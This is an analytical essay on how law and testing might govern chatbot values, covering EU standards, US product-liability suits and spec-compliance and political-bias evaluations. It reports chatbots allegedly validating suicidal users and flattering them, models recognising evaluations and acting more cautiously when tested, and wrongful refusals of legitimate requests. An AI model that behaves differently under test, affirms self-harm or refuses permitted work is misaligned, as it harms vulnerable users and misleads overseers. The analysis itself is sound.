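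Toy makers face similar trade-offs, since no toy is perfectly safe. But under EU law on fundamental rights, according to Kaminski and Selbst, the test is usually whether someone has violated a right, not whether the measurable harm exceeds a certain level. One of the twenty extra people the tool rejects might reasonably object that a low average doesn't justify treating them unfairly.

### Why engineers end up deciding questions of rights

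Technical standards should help the provider interpret words such as "acceptable". The Commission has asked two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them for the Act. These become harmonised standards once the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows them is then presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The standards are voluntary, but Kaminski and Selbst expect them to become the law in practice because companies want certainty.

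A standard for hiring tools would probably have to say how to measure unfair treatment. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. Software that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors about either group, but it selects 50% more men than women. To select 50 of each, it would have to reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. It would then pass a test that compares selection rates but fail one that compares error rates, which the first version passes. Neither test checks whether the employer's definition of "qualified" is fair.

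As with ISO's measures of bias, choosing one of these tests means taking a side, which is why critics say that engineers on standards committees settle questions of rights. Kaminski and Selbst find it "downright bizarre" to delegate such decisions to private bodies. *It's complicated* (2025) notes that standards may not be able to demand more than the Act does. If the Act required tests for discrimination in a system's input data but not in its output, a system could meet the standard and still discriminate, and the standard would give people a false sense of safety.

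The European process is more public than the one Hadfield and Clark criticised at ISO. CEN and CENELEC work at the Commission's request, and the Act calls for a balanced range of participants. If standards neglect fundamental rights, the Commission can replace them with its own specifications. In a 2024 ruling on toy standards, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

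These safeguards address secrecy better than they address who writes the standards. People may be able to read a fairness standard without having had any real say in it. The Commission could overrule the committees, but Kaminski and Selbst think it has less incentive than a court to reject a standard because it protects rights too weakly.

### Two diagnoses

The legal scholars Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, trace the difficulty to combining two legal traditions, product safety and fundamental rights. They argue that the combination can fail if it ignores the differences between the traditions, and they identify three problems.

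One difficulty is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than law. For example, ChatGPT led lawmakers to add new rules to a bill they were still drafting. Another is the "regulatory lens". An earlier working paper, Almada and Petit's *The EU AI Act* (2023), described the corresponding problem as "a mismatch between means and ends". According to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act*, one such mismatch is that product rules set out in advance what a manufacturer must do and have mostly relied on things that are easy to measure, whereas the meaning of a right such as free speech or non-discrimination emerges afterwards, as people argue about particular cases.

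The remaining problem is institutional path dependence, the tendency of institutions to keep working the way they were set up to work. Member states can choose who enforces the Act, and early plans differed widely. Finland gave a central role to its transport and communications agency, Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, and Luxembourg and Malta chose data protection authorities. An inspector who knows how to recall a faulty product may have little experience of weighing privacy against security. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) lists basic questions that were still open, including whether all fundamental rights would get equal protection and how market surveillance authorities would help identify breaches.

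Kaminski and Selbst put more weight on delegation. They call the Act a "legal exoskeleton" because its binding law and large fines surround unfinished technical standards. If the standards turn out weak, a company could comply fully with the Act while the Act did little to protect anyone's rights. They also point out that the Act offers far fewer routes to court than the EU's data protection law, under which people can sue both companies and regulators. Those lawsuits have reached the Court of Justice and allowed judges to develop the right to data protection.

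The two diagnoses overlap but imply different remedies. Better-trained authorities and more access to courts would help with the mismatch between traditions, but they would not give the public a larger role in writing the standards, which is closer to what the legitimacy argument supports.

### Has product law ever been only about injuries?

Defenders of the Act have two good replies. Kaminski and Selbst themselves make one of them, that the Act doesn't work alone. Data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply to a hiring tool with a CE mark, so the Act can concentrate on managing risk while other laws give individuals their rights. This makes the product safety approach easier to justify, but it also means an employer can't rely on the CE mark to show that using the tool is lawful.

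The other reply is that product law has long protected more than physical safety. EU rules for radio equipment cover interference with other people's signals and, for some devices, users' privacy. EU rules for lifts require manufacturers to design lift cars that disabled people can enter and use, where the size of the lift allows. Even the EU's general law on consumer products, which is still mainly about dangerous goods, links safety to the Charter.

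These examples show that product law can protect privacy and equal access. But for lifts, lawmakers had settled the main value question, whether disabled people should be able to use them, before engineers worked out how wide the door had to be. For hiring tools, lawmakers have required providers to control risks to fundamental rights, but the people writing the standards may still have to choose between definitions of fairness under which different applicants would get the job.

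## Can a contested value choice be a defect?

A standards committee can spend years defining fairness, but a court hearing an injury lawsuit has to decide whether the product was defective, with or without a finished standard. Families in the United States are now asking courts to decide whether chatbots are defective. Several of the defects they allege are the kind of choices developers write into their specs, such as how warmly a model should respond to a distressed user and whether it should ever end the conversation.

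### Two tests of a bad design

A car that leaves the factory with a cracked brake pipe has a manufacturing defect, and an expert can show this by comparing the car with the maker's drawings. If every car of that model has weak brakes because the engineers designed them that way, this comparison won't reveal the defect. American courts then use one of two tests for a design defect, or a combination of them.

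Under the **consumer expectations test**, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Jurors can apply this test from their own experience, for example to a ladder that collapses under a person of normal weight. It works less well when consumers have no idea how safe a product could be. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver blamed her car's design for the ankle injuries she suffered in a crash. California's Supreme Court held that jurors shouldn't use the test in such technical cases, because people don't learn from everyday experience how a car frame should behave in a particular collision.

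Under the **risk-utility test**, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how likely and how serious the injury was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. Many states require the claimant to point to a reasonable alternative design. But in California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

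Both tests belong to strict liability, under which the claimant doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Strict liability generally covers products but not services, so chatbot companies have good reason to call their chatbots services. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that if a court calls a chatbot a product, the chatbot falls under a well-developed body of law that some lawyers consider "highly punitive".

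### Europe decides that software is a product

The EU has largely settled that argument by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software falls outside the Directive if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. The Directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law.

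The test resembles the American consumer expectations test. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the recitals, the standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so the particular claimant's expectations don't count. The word "entitled" also lets a judge hold that people should get more safety than they have learned to expect.

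Judges can consider how a product learns after release. A manufacturer that still controls its software can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply a necessary safety update. Claimants also get help with proof, which matters when the evidence is on the developer's servers. A judge can order the company to disclose it, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

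The Directive is much narrower on harm. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Its recitals exclude claims based only on discrimination or a breach of privacy. The qualified applicant rejected by a hiring tool therefore has no claim under it, and neither does a voter who thinks a chatbot slanted its answer on immigration.

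It also excludes information itself, such as the contents of an e-book. European courts will have to decide how this applies to chatbots, because a chatbot's dangerous advice is both information and software output.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts have already faced a version of that problem. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and unfair trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. The defendants replied that the chatbot was a service and that the US Constitution protected its output as speech.

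In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. At that early stage, she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, so the company could argue the point again later. She allowed the product claims insofar as they concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Bosman, Park and Robinson, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Failing to check users' ages, for instance, would be a defect in the app.

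Commentators disagree about how much Judge Conway decided. According to one headline, she defined the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. The second reading is safer, because she treated the chatbot as a product for only some of the claims, and only at a stage when judges assume that the claimant's allegations are true. The parties settled before anyone could test them, so the case doesn't establish that Character.AI was defective.

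Her distinction resembles one from lawsuits over social media. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) reports that Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled in Los Angeles that a platform can't be liable in negligence for allowing certain content to appear, but that experts could testify about harm from the platform's design. Content and design are fairly easy to separate on a social network, because users write the posts and the company builds the feed. A chatbot's developer influences both, because the same training shapes the model's manner and its words. If parents sue because a chatbot told their lonely teenager that it loved him, their lawyer will argue that the statement is a design feature, while the company's lawyer will argue that it is expression.

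### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, claiming defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the parents' central allegation is that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and gave him technical information about methods.

In an amended complaint, the Raines also attacked OpenAI's written rules. They alleged that the company's 2022 guidelines told the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that the first Model Spec, in May 2024, told it to stay in the conversation, let the user feel heard and suggest sources of help. Choosing to keep talking is a contestable value choice. A refusal might keep a model from saying something dangerous, but it might also leave a desperate person feeling rejected. The same Spec told the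 model not to encourage or enable self-harm. If ChatGPT did what the Raines allege, it broke that rule, whatever one thinks of the decision to keep talking.

In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge joined the Raines' suit to eleven others over the Raines' opposition (*Order Re*, 2026). He paused all twelve, including any challenges to the claims' legal validity, until a trial judge took over. The design defects alleged in the petition behind the order include a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, constant availability and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions".

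By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In December, the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, and the families answer that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety is a defect in a product. Mondaq wrote in early 2026 that the court had not resolved whether OpenAI owed the Raines a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death.

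One of the newest cases in the group would be very hard to fit into Conway's distinction. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son, Mathias, and romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics. Mathias killed himself in April 2026. His father also alleges that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. The second allegation concerns a missing safeguard, while the first concerns ideas taught in any course on Roman philosophy. Few teachers, though, would discuss those ideas in that way with a child who had said he might kill himself.

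### Why informed people still disagree

Jurors could apply the consumer expectations test to a chatbot without much trouble if everyone expected the same things of it. But sensible people often disagree, for reasons that the philosopher John Rawls explained in *Political Liberalism* (1993) and called the burdens of judgment.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how con artists win the trust of elderly victims. The user could be a novelist, a worried daughter or a con artist. Rawls's six burdens all apply to the question of whether the model should answer:

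- **The evidence is hard to assess.** Nobody knows exactly how many people who ask this are criminals, or how much the answer would help them.
- **People weigh the same considerations differently.** Two people can agree that fraud and unhelpful refusals are both bad, but disagree about which is worse.
- **Concepts are vague.** It is unclear whether a general explanation counts as helping with fraud.
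- **Experience shapes judgement.** Someone whose mother lost her savings will probably see the request differently from a librarian who has spent a career resisting censorship.
- **Different kinds of reason support each side.** It is hard to compare protecting vulnerable people with respecting adults' freedom to learn.
- **No institution can make room for every value.** Whatever rule the developer picks, it gives up something worth having.

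More evidence would mainly help with the first of these.

The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that current alignment methods don't accommodate this sort of disagreement. They consider crowdsourcing (collecting many people's moral judgements), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI. A person who dislikes a model's answer to a controversial question could still have a reason to accept it. The reason could be epistemic, if the method makes the answer likely to be correct, or political, as when a voter accepts a law after losing a fair election. Schuster and Kilov argue that none of the three methods provides either kind of reason.

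Training on human feedback can hide disagreement over values. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer that the model answer the question about con artists and 40 per cent prefer a refusal. In the usual formula, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every rater were almost undecided, with a slight lean toward answering. The scores therefore don't show whether the public is divided or undecided, and training toward the higher score may make the minority's preferred response very rare.

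*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, supports part of this criticism. Most of the papers did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Smart and colleagues warn that this can reduce complex, culturally specific ideas to a choice between two options.

Steingrüber and Baum think Schuster and Kilov misunderstand the purpose of the three methods. They argue that the methods put norms into a model, and that someone still has to decide separately what the norms should be. Constitutional AI, for example, would work with a constitution that came from philosophers or from a public vote. This is a fair point about the methods, but Schuster and Kilov's criticism still applies to a company that picks its own raters and writes its own principles, as companies usually do. If such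 a company defended a design in court by citing its raters' preferences, it would show little more than what those raters liked.

### Fifteen refusals for seven harmful answers

People may disagree about whether a model is defective because they weigh harmful answers and wrongful refusals differently. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 borderline requests like the one about con artists. Model A wrongly refuses 20 and answers 5 harmfully, while Model B wrongly refuses 5 and answers 12 harmfully. Choosing A over B prevents seven harmful answers but causes fifteen more wrongful refusals.

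Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a wrongful refusal. Let one harmful answer count as *w* wrongful refusals. Model A's total cost is then 20 + 5*w*, and model B's is 5 + 12*w*. A is better when

20 + 5*w* < 5 + 12*w*,

which simplifies to *w* > 15/7, or about 2.1.

| One harmful answer counts as | Cost of model A | Cost of model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
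| 1 wrongful refusal | 25 | 17 | B |
| 2 wrongful refusals | 30 | 29 | B, barely |
| 3 wrongful refusals | 35 | 41 | A |
| 10 wrongful refusals | 70 | 125 | A |

A laboratory could make the counts very precise by repeating the test with a million requests, but it still wouldn't have measured *w*. Even the counts rest on some judgement, since someone had to decide which refusals were wrongful and which answers were harmful.

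Suppose one of model B's harmful answers leads to an injury, and the victim sues. Model A shows that a safer design was feasible. Under the risk-utility test, jurors who set *w* at 5 should find B defective, and jurors who set it at 1 should not. Neither group has made a mistake about the facts. The consumer expectations test has the same problem, because jurors who ask how safe a chatbot ought to be are implicitly choosing a value for *w*.

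Liability also pushes developers toward A. People injured by B's answers can sue, but a novelist whom A refuses has suffered no injury that product liability law recognises. Jurors may hear about the value of answering, but usually from the company trying to avoid paying damages. A developer that mainly fears lawsuits will therefore choose A, even if most of its users would put *w* below 2. The risk of losing customers to a more helpful competitor pushes the other way, but the two pressures need not balance at a sensible point.

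### Every safety rule contains a trade-off

A defender of the defect approach can reply that none of this is peculiar to chatbots. Lower speed limits, for example, save lives but make trips longer. The US Department of Transportation has valued the prevention of one death at more than $13 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. That figure plays the same role as *w*. People could argue about it indefinitely, but regulators act without unanimous agreement, as the AI Act's notion of an acceptable risk also shows.

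A design can be defective even when the trade-off behind it is contestable. Otherwise, hardly any design could be defective. The comparison with speed limits supports weighing harms against benefits, but it doesn't support leaving the weights to the developer. The Department of Transportation is a public agency that publishes its figure and answers to elected politicians. A chatbot developer doesn't normally publish a value for *w*, and may never have chosen one deliberately, since the trade-off can result from thousands of raters' decisions and a few training settings.

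Steingrüber and Baum divide the task of setting a model's norms into three steps: identifying the relevant reasons, measuring their relative strength, and combining them into a verdict. They note that experts could take some steps and the public others. In the example, testers would produce the counts, a public body would set *w* or a range for it, and combining them would be arithmetic.

### Juries already apply community standards

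Courts have long judged questions people disagree about. Jurors decide what a reasonable person would have done in negligence cases and apply their community's standards in American obscenity cases. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that judges must balance competing interests when rules and precedents don't settle a case. The judge then gives reasons, which guide later judges.

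A jury even has some of what advocates of public authorship want. Its members are ordinary citizens, and the company cannot overrule them, whereas OpenAI can reject public comments on its Model Spec. Juries are still a poor way to write general rules. They usually give no reasons, and they hear about a trade-off only because it went badly for someone. Jurors also come from one place. If the Habib case reaches a jury, Californians will decide how a chatbot should have talked about Stoicism with a boy in Lebanon. A bookseller can stock different titles in different towns, but a developer usually trains one model for users in many countries.

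### When a court doesn't need to choose

Almost nobody wants a chatbot to help plan a mass killing, and the defect approach suits values like this that are hardly contested. If informed people's estimates of *w* ranged from 100 to 100,000, they would all prefer model A to model B, so a court could call B defective without deciding whose estimate was right. Disagreement matters only when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, which is 2.1 in the example.

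Agreement on the value may not decide the case. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Both sides surely agree that the shooting was terrible, but they disagree about what OpenAI should have foreseen. A chatbot that treated more requests as suspicious might catch a few more killers, but it would also refuse or report more innocent people, so the threshold for *w* would be much higher than 2.1.

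A court can also avoid the choice if a better design was available. Suppose model C wrongly refuses 5 requests and answers 5 harmfully. It matches A on harmful answers and B on refusals, so it is better than both for any positive *w*. If the developer had tested C and dropped it to save money or keep users talking longer, jurors wouldn't need to agree on how to weigh refusals against harm. Lawsuits are good at uncovering such facts. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, notes that even companies that eventually win may first have to disclose their design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments to the other side.

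The developer's own spec can also serve as a standard. If a model gives instructions for self-harm although its spec forbids this, it departs from its maker's design, as the cracked brake pipe does. Excessive flattery, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, is often a failure of this kind. In another lawsuit against the company, the claimants say that ChatGPT validated a man's belief that his mother was spying on him, before he killed her and himself. A judge has allowed that case to continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If the allegation is true, it is hard to think of a reasonable set of values by which the chatbot behaved well. However, if specs are the standard, a developer could protect itself by writing a vaguer one.

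The defect approach therefore works best against failures that injure people and that nobody would defend as a policy, and much less well against a policy that thoughtful people do defend, such as staying in a conversation with a suicidal user. A court can still rule on that policy when someone dies, and perhaps it should, but its ruling will partly depend on the jurors' own value for *w*. If the developer wins, the verdict will mean only that it doesn't have to pay for this death, because the jurors won't have been asked whether it was entitled to set the policy for everyone else.

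Product liability doesn't work for value choices that injure no one, such as how a chatbot discusses immigration, because nobody could bring a claim.

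## Can a regulator test a model's values as it tests for hazards?

A regulator could test how a chatbot discusses immigration before the chatbot goes on sale, much as a laboratory drops toys and uses a cylinder to check whether any pieces are small enough to choke a child. Rules written by the public would also need a check like this, because without one a company could adopt them and then ignore them.

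"Testing a model's values" can mean asking any of three questions:

1. Does the model follow its specification?
2. Is the specification clear enough to decide cases?
3. Is it the right specification?

Researchers have workable methods for checking whether a model follows its spec and for finding where the spec is unclear. Nobody can test whether the spec is the right one, because people who agree about everything the model does may still disagree about what it should do.

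### Ten violations in 500 answers

*SpecEval*, a Stanford paper, split documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into individual statements, had a model write 20 prompts to test each one, and collected answers from 16 models. Other models then judged whether the answers complied. *SpecEval* argues that, at a minimum, a company's model should satisfy the company's own rules as judged by that company's own model. Anthropic's did so about 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on an earlier chatbot, Sparrow, so its low score may show little about what Google wanted from its newer models.

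OpenAI has since built its own test. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, a developer has told the chatbot to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. GPT-5 and other models helped write a short scoring rubric for each prompt, and OpenAI's researchers reviewed the rubrics. GPT-5 Thinking then scored each answer five times from 1 to 7, and the answer passed if the median was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur, so a formatting mistake counts as much as a mishandled emergency.

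A regulator would probably want a rate for ordinary use. Suppose it draws 500 answers at random from a chatbot's political conversations and finds that 10 break a rule against volunteering opinions. The violation rate is 2 per cent. Another 500 answers would give a slightly different count, so the regulator calculates a 95 per cent interval:

0.02 ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) ≈ 0.02 ± 0.012,

or roughly 0.8 to 3.2 per cent. This allows for chance in the sampling, but not for mistakes in the grading. A grader that wrongly flagged one compliant answer in fifty would also report about ten violations, even if the model never broke the rule.

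A rule's violation rate does not show whether the rule was well chosen. A rule requiring a chatbot to praise the government could have the same rate. China already requires chatbots to reach fixed pass rates on tests that include political content.

### When graders read the same rule differently

The haiku rule is easy to grade. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that are harder to grade by finding requests on which models disagree. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, then had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a thrilling story, with no moral lesson, about 14-year-old shoplifters.

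For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a rubric for scoring answers from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers used these rubrics to score answers from twelve Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI models. Over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

That could simply mean that the four companies want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested five OpenAI models, all subject to the same Model Spec. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models failed together on 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen requests, and on 5.1 per cent of requests where their answers differed sharply. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. In some of these cases, helping with a risky but possibly legitimate request broke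 a safety rule, while refusing broke the principle of assuming that users mean well.

The judges often disagreed as well. Any two of them reached the same verdict on 72 per cent of answers on average, which sounds respectable. But they flagged about 40 per cent of answers as problematic, and two judges flagging 40 per cent at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

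(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42,

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two laboratories that agreed this poorly about which toy parts fit in the cylinder would suspect their equipment.

A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 rated the answer as compliant with the Spec because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it as a violation of factual accuracy because of the omissions. They disagreed mostly because the Spec could be read either way. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to find the clauses that need a better definition or another example.

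A rule can also be clear and still badly worded. *SpecEval* found that most models scored poorly on OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm, partly because they explained how to perform CPR. The rule called for generic advice and a disclaimer, so the judges marked the explanations as violations. A regulator that fined companies for those scores would push them to make chatbots less useful in an emergency.

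### Two definitions of political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published tests that score models on political fairness. The table compares the tests in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | About 500 questions: 100 topics, each asked from five political angles | 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, on 150 topics |
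| **What counts as bias** | Stating political opinions as its own, one-sided coverage, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, unjustified refusals | Helping one side more fully than the other, with separate scores for refusals and for acknowledging opposing views |
| **Author of the rubric** | OpenAI, guided by its Model Spec | Anthropic |
| **Grader** | GPT-5 Thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
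| **Check on the grader** | Comparison with OpenAI's own reference answers | Agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% |
| **Main result** | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models | Even-handedness of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 |

Each company wrote the rubric and supplied the grader for a test of its own models, but the results still have some value. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test, and its own models didn't come first. Models also don't always favour their own answers when grading. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), which tested eleven models across several languages, Gemini rated its own answers as slightly less even-handed than two other judges did.

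The larger difficulty is that a rubric has to assume an answer to the question people disagree about. Under OpenAI's 2025 test, a model shows bias if it presents a political opinion as its own. Since October 2026, the Model Spec has let the model take a side when asked, so the same answer could fail the test and comply with the current Spec.

Another test can give a very different result. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), researchers made two models name a candidate in nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97 per cent. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. These models are newer than the ones Anthropic tested, but the results needn't conflict anyway, because a model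 could write equally well for both parties and still pick one party's candidates when made to choose.

There is also no single political centre to measure from. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) compared some 148,000 AI-written texts with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties. Most models were near the middle, while Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. A text in the middle of Swedish politics could be far from the centre in the United States.

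High agreement among graders doesn't show that their scores are accurate. Anthropic found that human graders agreed only 85 per cent of the time in a similar exercise, less often than the model graders did. But in *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judge models agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, and still didn't place a deliberately balanced answer at the centre of the scale.

Model judges' ratings of political slant have matched human ratings to varying degrees. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.85 in *Framing the Narrative* (2026) and 0.63 in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). The second study deliberately chose answers that the model judges tended to disagree on. Averaging the human ratings can also hide disagreement among the raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that this often made model judges look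 as good as human ones. It studied software tasks, but the problem seems likely to be worse in politics.

Regulators could instead ask ordinary users to judge models' values, which would give the public a part in the measurement. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and users trusted them more.

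### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model may also behave differently under test, even if nobody programmed it to. Anthropic warns that a model may act more cautiously in an evaluation than in real use, which would make it look safer than it is. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated.

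Anthropic's investigators examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated scenarios, and a judge model scored each transcript. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. On LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The scenarios were general alignment audits, so the figure may not apply to tests of political bias.

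Suppose the regulator in the earlier example had used artificial prompts instead of ordinary conversations, and the model had recognised half of them as tests. If the model never broke the rule on those but broke it 4 per cent of the time otherwise, the regulator would still expect about 10 violations in 500 answers and an interval of 0.8 to 3.2 per cent. The rate in ordinary use would be 4 per cent. Testing 50,000 answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate, to about 1.9 to 2.1 per cent.

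A clean result is weak evidence even without this problem. A model that broke a rule 0.6 per cent of the time would still pass all 500 random tests about one time in twenty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Testing a model on real conversations avoids the need for artificial prompts. OpenAI applied its bias test to a sample of actual ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all responses showed any sign of political bias. That total includes responses such as recipes and computer code, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. To repeat the test, a regulator would need access to people's private conversations.

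Outsiders can partly test a model's values by recruiting volunteers. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT set questions from their own accounts just before the midterm elections, with its memory of past conversations on and off. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the political slant of the answers. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small shift that an audit using only fresh accounts would have missed. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

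### Are public rules harder to audit than hazards?

Safety tests have an outside check that tests of values mostly lack. If children choke on toys that passed the cylinder test, hospitals will see the injuries and the regulator can change the cylinder. There are no comparable injury records to show that a test of a model's objectivity is faulty.

It could be especially hard to grade models against rules written by the public. Legislatures and citizens' panels often reach agreement by choosing words that each side can read in its own way. If three judge models can't agree on whether leaving out evolution is inaccurate, they would probably agree no more often on how to apply "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Vague terms in safety law are easier to turn into measurements when everyone agrees on the harm, as with choking.

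Supporters of public rules can reply that auditing is even harder when nobody has written the rules down. *SpecEval* could test only three companies' models against those companies' own rules. It tested models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba against other companies' rules. Without a written rule, an auditor can describe what a model does but can't call it a violation. The specifications that the EU's Code of Practice asks some developers to report are useful partly because they give auditors written rules to check against.

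Dated copies of every version of the Model Spec also let an auditor grade each model against the rules in force when OpenAI trained it. Guo and Wolfe note that older models scored lower partly because the Model Spec had changed since their training. The auditor needs to know about any unpublished instructions too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to being open about significant further changes to its models' behaviour, including those made through system messages or because of local laws.

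Researchers already test AI models against some rules written by public bodies. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* scored AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, against EU law and found that they complied 31 per cent of the time on average. Giving the agents the text of the law and worked examples of the breaches to avoid improved compliance but did not ensure it. The average rose to 44 per cent, and the best model reached 70 per cent.

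When graders disagree about how a public rule applies to a case, the body that wrote the rule could decide the case and publish its reasons. Auditors could then use that decision in the next round of tests. For the home-school curriculum, the body would have to decide whether leaving out evolution makes a science course inaccurate or only incomplete.

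## Do the EU's rules for general-purpose AI reach model values?

Checking a model against its developer's written rules requires a copy of them, and most of the leading American and European developers have agreed to give theirs to the European Commission. They agreed to this under a part of the AI Act that covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many different systems. The Act's high-risk rules hardly apply to a chatbot's answer about immigration, but its rules for general-purpose models apply to the model behind the chatbot, whatever people ask it.

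Several of these rules come close to regulating values. The weakest is a phrase in an annex, and the strongest is a duty to report the model's specification.

### What a model is "designed to optimise for"

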